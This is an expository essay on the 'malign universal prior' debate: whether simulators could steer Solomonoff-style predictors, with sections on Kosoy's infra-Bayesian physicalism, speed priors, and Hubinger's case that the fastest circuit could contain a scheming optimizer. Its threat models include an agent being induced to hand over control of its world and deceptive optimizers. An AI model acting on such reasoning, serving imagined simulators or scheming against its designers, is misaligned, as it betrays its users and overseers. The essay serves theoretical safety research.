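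The reasoning about the simulators' motives is the weakest part of the story, and Matolcsi has low confidence in it. One commenter argued that living in a simulation tells you almost nothing about what its creators want, since nearly any goal could lead someone to run one. Matolcsi answered that an oracle with enough computing power could probably learn a little, which would be enough. Matolcsi also argued that all the simulators would benefit if people gave power to an AI whose job was to work out what simulators want and provide it.

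Another commenter proposed building the oracle to care only about giving accurate answers to its makers in the real world. This would set the stakes in every simulation to zero, and it would solve the problem if somebody could define "the real world" in a way the oracle could apply.

### How the universal prior comes back in

If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so it no longer makes sense to ask which kind is more numerous. One has to weight them instead, and a common proposal is to do so as Solomonoff induction does, by the simplicity of each universe and of each moment's location within it. A single simulation in an easily described place could then have more weight than a huge number in places that are hard to describe. Matolcsi finds weighting moments "very wacky". Under this proposal, for example, humanity could have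 gained weight by making the hottest object in the known universe, because that made us easier to locate.

Matolcsi considers the two versions of the argument otherwise the same, and thinks questions about life in very simple universes hardly matter, because if no life can arise in them, the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. Wyeth, who was still a skeptic when the post came out, commented that this was a correct generalization, and thought it also showed that nothing important in the original argument depended on reliable calculations.

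However, weighing the stakes works much better in the counting version. Simulators presumably won't spend more on simulations than they hope to gain, so the total at stake inside the simulations should usually be less than the total at stake in the real world. There is no such limit when hypotheses are weighted by description length. In the generous case from earlier, the simulators' program was about 200 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis, which gives it about 10^60 times the weight, so the real decision would have to matter about 10^60 times as much as the simulated one to compensate. Calculating expected values also requires a prior over worlds, as one of Matolcsi's commenters pointed out, so weighing the stakes doesn't avoid the question of whether the prior is any good.

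### Whether there is a probability to be right about

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) gives a rough estimate for the simulation argument. A species passes only once through the period in which it either spreads to many planets or dies out, and the minds living then use very little of the universe's energy. Matolcsi says that even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilization spends a billionth of its resources on simulating such minds, the simulated minds would vastly outnumber the real ones.

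The arithmetic is plausible. Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output, a thousand years is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime, and human bodies use about five millionths of the energy that reaches Earth. Multiplying these gives about 2 × 10^(−22) of the Sun's total energy. A billionth of a billionth is 10^(−18), or 5,000 times as much, and most stars probably have no civilization. But the argument is simplest if one civilization in a billion actually runs the simulations. If the one-in-a-billion chance is instead our uncertainty about whether any civilization ever does, there are probably no simulations. Whether we should still expect to be in one depends on a disputed rule about how to count observers.

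Matolcsi now declines to give a probability for being in a simulation, and uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to explain why. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of each waking. At every waking she can bet on heads, winning $2 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. If she always bets, she breaks even on average, because she wins $2 half the time and loses $1 twice the other half. These odds correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

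If she bets pieces of chocolate, the answer can change. Let p be the probability at which she would be equally happy to get the chocolate from a random number generator as from the coin landing heads. If she thinks that eating two identical pieces and forgetting both is no better than eating one, then she only cares about her chance of getting chocolate at least once:

1/2 = ½ · p + ½ · (1 − (1 − p)²), which gives p ≈ 0.38

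Her information about the coin is the same in both cases, but the odds differ because of how she values repeated experiences. The probability of being in a simulation is hard to define for the same reason. Matolcsi prefers to define probabilities by imaginary bets in which the prize is a happy planet appearing far away. But a bet on whether we are in a simulation must also specify whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation.

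When such questions come up, Matolcsi asks what decision is at stake and mostly acts as though we are not in a simulation. This approach is sensible for a person, but it doesn't fix an automated predictor that outputs a probability. Matolcsi thinks every formal prior proposed so far has this problem.

### Kosoy's diagnosis

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the predictor's belief is at fault. In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that Xu was wrong to treat the problem as an oddity of the Solomonoff prior, because any sufficiently powerful AI would be vulnerable if it were a *Cartesian predictor*. Such a predictor models its observations from outside and does not assume that it is a computation in the world.

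Kosoy illustrates this with a story. You wake up with no memories in a chalk circle. Seven wizards have summoned you to save their world, and they call you the Holy One. You soon understand the world's laws better than they do, but you keep wondering why you are the Holy One and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid or a random clump of water in the sea. To find out, you develop "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. You find that many civilizations would want to simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. The simulation hypothesis doesn't explain the world's laws especially well, but it explains very well why you are the Holy One, so you start serving the simulators.

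The story has three essential conditions:

- The reasoner favors simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions.
- It can reason well enough to work out metacosmology.

Kosoy thinks any powerful agent must favor simple explanations, so the danger extends to speed priors and neural networks. Relying on an AI to be too weak for metacosmology is risky, because the protection disappears as the AI improves. That leaves the second condition to remove.

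The second condition matters because every Cartesian hypothesis needs a *bridge rule*, Kosoy's name for the pointer and reading rule that pick out one observer's data. Suppose that in the intended hypothesis, our physics takes 1,000 bits and the bridge rule takes 500. In the simulators' hypothesis, their physics takes 1,100 bits, selecting a world with our laws from those they simulate takes 200, and reading the output takes 50, because they put it somewhere easy to find. The simulators' hypothesis is then 150 bits shorter, at 1,350 bits against 1,500. If neither hypothesis had to include a bridge rule, the intended one would be 300 bits shorter, at 1,000 against 1,300.

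These lengths are invented, but there is a general reason to expect a change in this direction. Any program that specifies our laws by way of the simulators' universe is still a description of our laws, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest one. As in the earlier comparisons, any large saving has to come from a shorter way of picking out the observer.

This is an answer to Wyeth's original objection. The Holy One's belief follows correctly from a prior that treats being the Holy One as surprising and in need of explanation. We have less reason to be surprised, because we know that anything able to ask the question must be a reasoner of some kind.

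### Whether ordinary motives would resist

A reader of the review replied that people don't behave like the Holy One. The story gives its hero a desire to help "whomever has summoned you". A person in that situation would want to help the wizard in front of them, help their summoner and save the world. Normally these wishes lead to the same actions, and when they conflict, the concrete ones tend to override the abstract ones. The reader was confident that no metacosmological argument could persuade them to stab their family.

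Kosoy asked the reader to imagine being highly confident that simulators would send the reader's whole family to heaven if the reader stabbed them, and to hell if not. People already let surgeons cut their relatives open for the relatives' own good, and some do strange things because they believe in heaven and hell. The reader found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument, and thought that strange religious acts usually have more direct motives. Kosoy attributed this doubt to the fact that nobody knows metacosmology. People might find it much more convincing if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

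This reply shows that a false belief about simulators needn't control what an agent does, but it helps only if the agent has other motives of the right kind. Matolcsi's oracle has no affection for the farmer and was built only to predict observations. The reader suggested making an AI averse to rethinking its whole picture of the world because of such arguments, so that it would stop and ask for help. Kosoy thought something like this might be possible but not trivial.

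The reader also asked why a clever AI couldn't find the flaw by itself, as Kosoy had. Kosoy answered that the attack depends on one's point of view. The simulation hypothesis looks convincing to the Holy One but much less so to a milkmaid, whom nobody has a reason to target. The AI and its users may therefore end up with different beliefs.

Kosoy thought that a Cartesian predictor might learn to reason as part of the world by finding a hypothesis that is itself an agent, one that reasons about physics properly and aims to keep its own weight high. But this agent would have its own goals, so the predictor might escape the simulators but then depend on another agent that doesn't share its users' goals.

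### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy's proposed remedy, developed with Alexander Appel and published in 2021, is *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An ordinary Bayesian describes uncertainty with one probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian uses a set of distributions and plans for the worst one. This suits an agent that is part of its world, because such an agent can't contain a complete model of something larger than itself.

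A hypothesis in this theory describes which physical states are possible and how they relate to the results of computations, rather than generating a stream of observations. A fixed mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different result from the program would require different physical facts. The theory needs a special kind of uncertainty because if the agent were already certain of every program's result, all programs would count as running. The agent finds itself by checking where the universe runs the agent's own source code, and on what inputs. Since the same operation applies to every hypothesis, none needs extra bits to specify its own bridge rule.

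The agent's goals must also refer to computations, and in the current version of the theory, running more computations can never make things worse. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and a selfish agent can never prefer death to any other fate. Many people would disagree, and Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory.

Kosoy says only that the theory takes away the malign hypotheses' "astronomical advantage", and another participant in the discussion of Xu's post doubted that this would be enough. The simulators would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions, and a safeguard such as a confidence threshold requires the true hypothesis to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one couldn't. Kosoy also suspected that two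 such agents in the same universe, such as an AI and its user, would necessarily reach the same beliefs, but had no proof or even an exact statement of the theorem.

The other participant preferred to change how the agent makes decisions. The agent would choose actions by their expected consequences for everything it values, and use Solomonoff induction only to estimate those consequences. Malign hypotheses might dominate the predictions of the agent's own experiences without dominating the things it considers morally important. This approach resembles Matolcsi's advice about stakes, but it requires the agent to know what it values. An agent that had to learn this by observing a human would be vulnerable again, since simulators could show it a false human.

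### Predictors that model themselves

Researchers have more recently tried to embed a universal predictor in its world with less drastic changes. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI, the agent built on Solomonoff induction, to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. The paper studies joint AIXI, a variant that uses the universal prior to predict its own actions along with its observations.

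This change can stop the model from learning even a simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider one that repeats the agent's last action back as its observation. They show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole series of observations shrinks to zero, while the ordinary AIXI model keeps it above a fixed positive number. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one at each step lets the joint model learn any deterministic environment. An adversary chooses the bad action sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself.

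A more successful approach uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. It answers at random when any definite answer would create a contradiction. This lets a predictor consider worlds that contain predictors as powerful as itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to define agents whose hypotheses are whole universes with the agent inside. The agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and the true universe is always among their hypotheses. Ensuring that the hypotheses include the true universe is called the grain-of-truth problem. Wyeth announced another paper on it in August 2025.

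Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate. Similar reasoning supports Matolcsi's calculation for the alien treaty. A real oracle and its simulated copies will give the same answer, so the oracle should add up the consequences of that answer in reality and in the simulations.

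But even if an agent predicts its own actions, a program that computes a whole universe must still specify where to find that agent's actions and observations. This bridge rule adds to the program's length, and simulators can still offer a location that takes fewer bits to specify. A participant in the discussion of Xu's post expected a reflective oracle to leave the problem with malign hypotheses unchanged. Knowing that the true universe is among the hypotheses doesn't settle the matter either, because the mixture in Christiano's argument already contains the intended hypothesis.

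### Why Wyeth partly changed sides

By April 2025 Wyeth had accepted part of Kosoy's diagnosis, after conversations at a conference with Kosoy, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat. Solomonoff induction does not inherently favor hypotheses in which a computer in the world is making the predictions. Wyeth calls this a "mistake" that an attacker might be able to exploit.

In Wyeth's version of the argument, Adversaria simulates many simple universes from the perspective of their important decision-makers, and changes what happens just after they decide. The people of Predictoria worry that they may be in one of these simulations, so they try to guess which choices the simulators would punish. Wyeth then lists what this story requires. Adversaria must:

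- have a short description;
- evolve intelligent life;
- do so fairly early in its history;
- have inhabitants who care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake;
- have a lot of computing power to spare;
- perhaps coordinate with other worlds like itself.

Predictoria must be computable. It should preferably be simple, because otherwise Adversaria will have to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

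These demands make the story less likely, but not all of them by many bits. The first is already counted in the program's length. If each of the other five demands on Adversaria held in only one suitable universe in ten, together they would add about 17 bits, which would matter only if the competing hypotheses were close in weight. The demand on Predictoria's inhabitants is different, because if they can't work out what Adversaria wants, Adversaria will fail to influence them however much weight it has.

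Wyeth compares the argument to an argument from design. In that argument, it is surprising to find yourself a conscious being and not a rock, so perhaps a conscious creator made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, and you should find out what this creator wants in case it punishes you. Wyeth summarizes this as "I think, therefore God exists." Wyeth had assumed that Occam's razor would protect Solomonoff induction from such reasoning, but now thinks it is more susceptible than humans are, because finding itself "running inside of a robot" would surprise it.

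The surprise is partly justified, since a robot could only run an approximation to Solomonoff induction, and the argument might not apply to that. Wyeth also thinks that Adversaria starts with no drastic advantage over the alternatives and loses weight as time passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and is unsure whether the question matters for AI alignment at all.

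### Refusing to be influenced

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the problem is one of decision theory. An agent known to ignore simulators would give them no reason to simulate it, much as a person who never pays ransoms is a poor target for kidnappers.

The commenter put this in terms of probabilities. Let O be the agent's observations, q the real world, and s a world in which simulators reproduce those observations in order to influence the agent. The simulators are malign if p(s | O) is greater than p(q | O). But they only create s if they expect the agent to respond, so:

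p(s | O, the agent ignores simulators) = 0 < p(q | O, the agent ignores simulators)

An agent that takes this into account should decide to ignore the simulators, and can then conclude that it isn't in one of their simulations.

Another commenter objected that an agent needs beliefs about whether simulators exist, what they want and how they would respond to its policy before it can reason like this. These beliefs come from its prior, which may be malign. To the agent, a malign hypothesis looks like an ordinary belief about how the world works, not an attack. The agent's model might suddenly predict that most available actions will be disastrous, without any reference to a simulation. The agent can't simply decide to ignore its own model, and a suspicion that the model is malign is also a belief.

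The first commenter answered that the agent's beliefs about its situation should themselves depend on the policy it is considering. But this requires a theory of what would be true if an agent's reasoning reached a different conclusion, and both commenters knew that nobody had formalized one. The zero in the equation above applies only to simulators who can predict the agent's policy and simulate it purely to gain influence. Solomonoff induction only makes predictions and has no policy to change, so the refusal would have to come from its user.

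A third commenter argued that the simulators are in effect offering the agent a trade, which is fair only if the prior is correct. If their universe does have most of the weight, the agent benefits from serving them in return for rewards there. But if the prior overrates their universe by even a few orders of magnitude, they can persuade the agent to give up its whole universe for a small share of theirs.

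Wyeth thought experience should correct such an error, because the simulation hypothesis loses weight when the promised rewards don't arrive. Threats can remain credible for longer than promises, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the punishment was real. The commenter replied that the simulators could ask for something irreversible, such as control over the agent's world, which the agent would hand over before it could learn that the reward wasn't coming.

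## What changes when computation is limited

The argument so far has assumed that the simulated agents and the people they hope to deceive have unlimited time to compute. In 2024 nostalgebraist objected that neither group can have it. The agents live inside a computer program, so everything they do is computable. The universal prior isn't computable, so they can neither calculate it nor simulate anyone else calculating it.

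### Looking for someone to deceive

In Christiano's argument, the agents search other universes for people who base important decisions on the universal prior. nostalgebraist asked what kind of universes these could be. If the physics of these universes allows people to compute uncomputable functions, the agents can't simulate them. If the universes are computable, nobody in them uses the universal prior; at best, they use a substitute that runs a finite number of programs for a finite time.

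The agents' writing changes the universal prior because their universe is one of its programs. But the people they can study rely on the substitute, so the argument is incomplete unless the agents have some reason to think their writing will change the substitute too.

Suppose the substitute does run the agents' program. Then the agents' simulation of the user contains a copy of the agents, who are simulating the user, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, because the computer also has to deal with irrelevant galaxies and with all the other programs the user is running. If the inner copy advances one step for every thousand steps of the agents' own universe, it has reached only step 10^17 when they are at step 10^20. When they see the user read a bit from the inner copy, they are looking at something they wrote long ago and can no longer change. They could guess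 that the user will read the same place again, but to choose what to write there they would have to forecast the user's world a very long way ahead. (Charlie Steiner's version, described earlier, avoids the loop but gives the user a device that no computable universe contains.)

The other difficulty is that people will probably choose a substitute that favors fast programs, because they don't want to wait for a program to simulate billions of years of physics before it predicts the next bit. The agents' program is short but extremely slow, so they can't influence these faster methods. They can influence the universal prior, but nobody they can simulate uses it.

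A commenter on nostalgebraist's post similarly argued that any approximation we could run on our own computers would give the agents' programs a weight of exactly zero, because none of them would finish in time. The commenter still sided with Christiano, since somebody in a universe with far more computing power could run those programs to the end.

### Reasoning about a predictor without running it

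A commenter answered nostalgebraist by comparing the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust and exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without building a second government and hiring copies of all ten experts. Someone objected that the other nine experts are doing the same, so the expert has to predict people who are predicting the expert. The commenter replied that this is an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once, and that some people play such games better than others.

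Another commenter gave an example from geometry. Several people have to find the volume of a pyramid, each from different measurements, and everyone knows what kind of measurements the others have. A good geometer can work out who will get an exact answer and who will only narrow it down, without simulating anybody's thoughts. This works if all of them are perfect at geometry, because then nobody has to predict mistakes. The commenter thought that advanced civilizations might be predictable in the same way, but had no proof.

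These replies are most convincing if the user also reasons about the prior instead of running its programs. A user might ask which simple universes contain life and what that life would want, and then guess what the universal prior predicts. This takes a limited amount of thought, which the agents could simulate without simulating themselves. Christiano had a user like this in mind when he answered Cohen. As one participant noted, the better such a user reasons about the prior, the more control the agents get. But the user also has to decide to trust whatever the universal prior would predict, and the designers of a predictor don't have to build that in.

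nostalgebraist had a more general doubt about steering a search from inside. If one of the programs in a search understands the whole search well enough to steer it, you could throw away the other programs and just consult that one. The first commenter partly agreed. A predictor that made the best possible use of its computing time would have no room for agents, because nothing inside it could predict better with a share of the same time. But the predictors that people build are not optimal. One that tests millions of programs by brute force wastes most of its effort, and a cleverer learner among those programs could outpredict the rest. If that learner had goals, the problem would return, even though no program had simulated a universe.

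### The comparison with a boundary layer

The same commenter also defended using an idealized theory. Computer scientists often estimate how long a program will take by analyzing the worst case. The estimate is sometimes far too pessimistic, but people who know the field can tell when to correct it. Similarly, we could assume that the agents approximate the universal prior well and adjust for the errors later.

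nostalgebraist replied with an example from fluid mechanics. Air with no viscosity at all would slide freely past a wing. With any viscosity, however small, the air touching the wing sticks to it, and the speed changes across a thin *boundary layer*. Lower viscosity makes the layer thinner but never removes it. It takes up a tiny fraction of the air and still has a large effect on the forces on the wing. An engineer who sets the viscosity to zero therefore gets an answer that is badly wrong, even for air whose viscosity is very close to zero. Mathematicians call this a singular perturbation problem, and nostalgebraist thinks that pretending the agents can compute the universal prior creates one.

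If the agents could consult the exact prior, it would be the same prior that contains them. In reality they consult an approximation, whose own simulated agents consult a cruder one, and so on. Each level's outcome depends on the level inside it, so we need to know how the whole series behaves. If every level added an error of 1%, the errors could add up to 100% after a hundred levels. nostalgebraist didn't claim to know whether this would happen, but argued that the idealized version leaves the question out.

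The commenter thought the errors would probably stay small, and pointed to chess programs. A chess program can't search every sequence of moves and replies to the end, but it can still play well if it treats the moves deep in the tree as random. Chess may be a favorable case, though, because a small misjudgment ten moves ahead usually has little effect on the value of the next move. By contrast, agents who are slightly wrong about a user's machine, or about when the user starts reading, might lose all their weight with that user.

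The discussion then turned to reflective oracles, the imaginary devices from the last section that answer at random when any definite answer would create a contradiction. A critic argued that agents couldn't send a message through a prior built on such an oracle. If they looked at the prediction of their own message and then wrote something else, the oracle could only answer at random. If they wrote whatever it predicted, many messages would be consistent, and nothing would determine which one the oracle predicted. The commenter replied that consistency could still narrow the options a lot. If only 2 of 2^100 possible messages are consistent, 99 of the 100 bits are settled. But the agents benefit only if the consistent messages are ones they want to send. Participants on both sides thought the question needed a formal model, which nobody had.

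### Induction with fixed limits

It is easier to say what happens if we limit Solomonoff induction directly. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, defines a version that a computer could run in principle:

1. Fix a program length of N bits, an amount of memory, and a maximum of T steps.
2. Treat every string of N bits as a program, and give them all the same weight.
3. Stop any program that reaches the end of its memory or has run for T steps.
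4. Update the weights on the data as usual.

This still favors short programs, because the shorter a program is, the more often it appears among the N-bit strings with different padding.

The main guarantee still holds, but only relative to programs within the limits. It no longer implies that the inductor will do nearly as well as the true source of the data, which may take too long to run. If the best program within the limits loses a tenth of a bit more per step than the true source, the inductor can also lose that much more at every step, forever, without violating the guarantee.

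The choice of universal machine also matters more. One machine can still run another's programs through an interpreter, which adds a fixed number of bits to each program, but only if there is enough extra time and memory to run the interpreter. Otherwise, a program that barely meets the limits on one machine will exceed them on the other.

*From SLT to AIT* gives no theoretical reason to expect good programs within the limits. In practice, people predict many things fairly well with the computers they have, and Bushnaq suggests this may be connected to how much of the world can be described in abstract terms. The inductor itself would still be useless in practice, because with 100-bit programs and a million steps for each, it would need about 10^36 steps, or roughly 40 billion years at 10^18 steps per second.

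### When the limit excludes our own universe

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* noted that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^25 in a year, too few to update each of the 10^27 air molecules in a room even once. Any practical limit therefore excludes the intended hypothesis in its original form, which computes our universe from the beginning.

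It also excludes simulators whose universe is anything like ours. A much smaller universe could fit. A Game of Life grid with a million cells on each side has 10^12 cells, so the same computer could run it for about 3 × 10^13 ticks. Intelligent life would have to evolve and then predict our data within that time. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but it is much harder than the task in Christiano's argument.

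The programs that remain have to use shortcuts. The commenter worried that these programs wouldn't resemble scientific theories, and that the inductor would work only because it had searched an enormous number of programs for one that happened to fit. The commenter questioned why such a program would generalize well. A defender of the limited inductor answered that science uses shortcuts too, and that most science outside particle physics is a search for better approximations. The commenter replied that we judge a theory such as evolution by its own simplicity, without counting the approximations we use to work out its consequences.

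They also disagreed about whether the winning program might contain another learner. The defender thought this would almost never happen, because a general learner that ends up running a particular predictor is a longer program than the predictor alone. The commenter replied that a description of a moderately complicated world can easily be longer than a learner.

Both can be right, depending on the learner's prior. Suppose the direct predictor is 5,000 bits long and makes no errors, while a learner is 500 bits long and has to discover the same regularities from the data. By the usual guarantee, the learner loses at most as many bits as it takes to write the predictor in the learner's own language. If that is also 5,000 bits, the learner's length plus its loss could be as high as 5,500 bits, and the direct predictor may win. If the learner's language suits our world better and the predictor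 takes only 3,000 bits in it, the learner's total is at most 3,500 bits and it wins by at least 1,500, provided it can finish learning within the time limit.

A learner that wins in this way might have a more sensible prior than the inductor that found it, or it might have goals. Again, we can't tell which from the guarantee on total loss.

### Charging for time

A fixed limit of T steps gives full weight to a program that takes T steps and none to one that takes T + 1. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) uses a gradual penalty instead. The prior it defines is based on an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of k ≤ i bits for 2^(i−k) steps. In phase 30, for example, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps and a 20-bit program about a thousand. The prior gives less weight to output that first appears in later phases, so it favors programs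 that are short and fast.

A more convenient formula comes from Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. Up to a constant factor, a program of k bits that takes t steps to print the data has the following weight:

Schmidhuber's speed prior: 2^(−2k) / t

The variant proposed by Filan and colleagues: 2^(−k) / t

Under both priors, doubling a program's running time halves its weight. Each extra bit of program length divides the weight by four under Schmidhuber's prior and by two under the variant. Under the variant, all the data that take more than t steps to compute have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

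The earlier argument about total loss still works if we add the charge for time. If a program of k bits prints the data x in t steps, its share alone gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ k + log₂ t

where S is the variant. Suppose a 1,000-bit program needs n² steps to print n bits. After a million bits, the total log loss is at most 1,000 + 40 = 1,040 bits. After a billion, it is at most 1,060. The limit keeps rising, but very slowly.

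For data that involve chance, Filan and colleagues compare the variant with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If that predictor is expected to make L errors, the variant makes at most this many more on average:

2D + 2√(L · D)

Here D grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, as long as some program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time (roughly, the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the data). If L is 10,000 and D is 50, the bound is about 1,500 extra errors.

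The same proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior because that prior counts a program's length twice. A program that prints a record of coin flips has to contain the results, so each flip adds one bit to its length and two bits to its penalty. The proof therefore allows an extra bit of loss per flip. Filan and colleagues leave open whether the prior actually predicts random data that badly.

| Method | Weight of a k-bit program that takes t steps | What the guarantee covers | Time to compute it |
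|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^(−k) | Any computable source | No program can compute it |
| Fixed limits | 2^(−k) within the limits, otherwise 0 | Comparison with any program within the limits | About 2^N × T steps |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(−2k) / t | Data that a program generates without chance in polynomial time | Exponential in the length of the data |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 2^(−k) / t | Sources that a program can estimate in polynomial time, including random ones | Doubly exponential |

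The times for the two speed priors are worst-case upper bounds for approximating them closely. The variant has the stronger guarantee but seems much harder to compute. When a polynomial-time program generates the data, Schmidhuber's prior can be approximated in polynomial time, while the best known method for the variant takes exponential time.

### What a slow universe would cost

Since 2^100 is about 10^30, a program that takes 10^30 steps is penalized about 100 bits for its running time. Suppose the agents' program takes that long and a rival program prints the same data almost immediately. If the agents have saved only the 30 to 40 bits that Xu's guesses imply, they are 60 to 70 bits behind. If they have the 200-bit lead from the generous case earlier, they are still 100 bits ahead. Schmidhuber's original speed prior would double that lead to 400 bits and leave them 300 ahead, so it gives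 less protection here than the variant.

The intended hypothesis is slow too, however. Suppose it takes 10^120 steps to compute our universe and read the camera, which gives it a penalty of about 399 bits. An extra 10^30 steps would then add almost nothing to the agents' penalty. To be penalized 100 bits more than the intended hypothesis, they would have to take 10^30 *times* as long, or 10^150 steps.

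A program that uses shortcuts could at first beat both the intended hypothesis and the agents' program. If it takes 10^20 steps, its time penalty is about 66 bits, 332 fewer than for the intended hypothesis. It can be up to 332 bits longer, or lose that many more bits in prediction, before it falls behind. But if its shortcuts lose it a hundredth of a bit per prediction, that advantage is gone after about 33,000 predictions. A slow program that predicts more accurately then overtakes it, because the speed prior's penalty is too mild to exclude slow programs permanently. The agents' program may be one of these.

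Filan and colleagues prove that some slow programs lose their influence as the data get longer. If one program prints the data, the share of the weight held by programs whose running time grows faster than that program's shrinks to zero. The result doesn't cover a program that is always a thousand times slower, because its running time grows at the same rate, and its penalty is only about 10 bits.

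A long prehistory also has to be computed only once, so the extra penalty it adds shrinks as the output grows. Suppose the agents need 10^50 steps to evolve and then print each bit as fast as an honest program, which takes 10^10 steps per bit. After a million bits, the agents have taken about 10^34 times as long as the honest program, and their penalty is 113 bits larger. After 10^16 bits, Steiner's figure for a lifetime of experience, it is only 80 bits larger.

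### Whether the fastest program could be malign

A much stronger penalty would select for speed alone. In 2018 Christiano asked whether this would remove malign programs, using circuits to frame the question. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations, called gates, with no loops. To repeat a calculation a million times, a circuit needs a million copies of the gates that perform it, so its size measures how much computing it does. A short program that runs a universe for 10^100 steps would become a circuit with at least 10^100 gates.

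Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would never be malign. If a circuit contains an agent that predicts well only because this serves its goals, some of the circuit's gates must compute whether the agent should cooperate. You could delete those gates and fix the answer as "yes." The resulting circuit would predict equally well and could never stop cooperating, and it would be smaller, so the original circuit wasn't the smallest.

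*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* makes a similar argument. While performing its task, a deceptive system has to keep track of both its own goal and what its designers want. A strong enough speed penalty might select against this extra computation.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that the smallest circuit could still be deceptive, because the fastest solution to a task may include a search. If a task has a million cases and each needs its own 1,000-gate solution, the solutions need a billion gates in total. A general search that finds the right solution for each case as it comes up might need only ten million gates. The search might produce an *optimizer*, a procedure that looks for actions that achieve some goal, and its goal might differ from the designers'.

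For this to happen, the tasks must be varied enough that searching takes fewer resources than storing the answers. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* accepts this part, and says there are strong reasons to expect both simplicity and speed priors to select programs that learn as they run, given enough variety and large enough models. The search over programs must also judge candidates by their results, so that an optimizer with the wrong goal can pass. Such an optimizer must also be easier to find than one with the right goal or a solution with no goals.

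Christiano's deletion argument is harder to apply here, because the circuit's design contains no particular agent whose gates you could remove. But it must still have enough gates to run whatever the search finds, so wasteful thinking makes the circuit bigger.

Whether a speed penalty favors honest candidates over scheming ones depends on how the computation used by scheming compares with the computation used by the search. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a search finds a scheming candidate after 2^20 tries. An honest one takes 5 more bits to specify, so finding it takes 2^25 tries. If each test takes 1,100 gates in the first search and 1,000 in the second, finding the scheming candidate takes about 1.2 billion gates and finding the honest one takes about 34 billion. Searching through candidates in order of length therefore restores some of the preference for short descriptions that the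 speed penalty was supposed to remove. The result would be different if a more efficient search could find the honest candidate. Hubinger's argument makes it plausible that the fastest solution to some tasks is misaligned, but doesn't show how common such tasks are.

Penalizing computation time can also exclude the program people want. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses a "reporter," a program trained to answer questions about what another AI knows. The reporter could translate that AI's knowledge directly, or it could imitate what a human would say. Direct translation might take unlimited computation, so a prior that penalizes time could favor the imitator unless the prior is very carefully adjusted.

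### What an approximation gives up

Much of the appeal of Solomonoff induction comes from its guarantee for every computable source. No predictor that a computer can run has such a guarantee, by Putnam's argument from the first section. Sterkenburg treats this as a basic conflict between being computable and having the guarantee, and notes that Putnam raised it when he criticized the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction.

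Putnam's construction works against the speed priors too. If a polynomial-time algorithm could closely approximate a speed prior, another could generate a sequence on which the approximation was wrong at every step. But the guarantee allows only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence, so no such approximation exists. Filan and colleagues note that the universal prior and both speed priors each succeed on a whole class of sequences and therefore can't belong to that class.

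The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this creates a dilemma, because defenders of Solomonoff induction can't rely on both of two answers they give to critics. They answer the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by saying that people with different machines will come to agree as they see more data. They also say that computable approximations exist, since Solomonoff induction itself can't be computed. But people who use computable approximations don't always come to agree. For example, if the best predictor needs 90% of the time limit on one person's machine and 110% on another's, the second person will never consider it, and the two may disagree forever.

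An approximation of the universal prior from below eventually converges, but nostalgebraist pointed out that you never know how close it has come. Samples from a machine fed with coin flips don't help much with prediction either, because you need samples that begin with your own data. If those data have a probability of 2^(−300), you would need about 10^90 samples to expect one match.

The same caution applies to inferring malignity. Suppose the agents' program is 20 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis but takes 10^60 steps to print our data, while the intended hypothesis takes 10^40. With a limit of 10^50 steps, only the intended hypothesis finishes, so these agents have no influence. With a limit of 10^70, both finish, and the agents' program gets about a million times as much weight. The approximation with the higher limit is closer to the universal prior and more dangerous to use.

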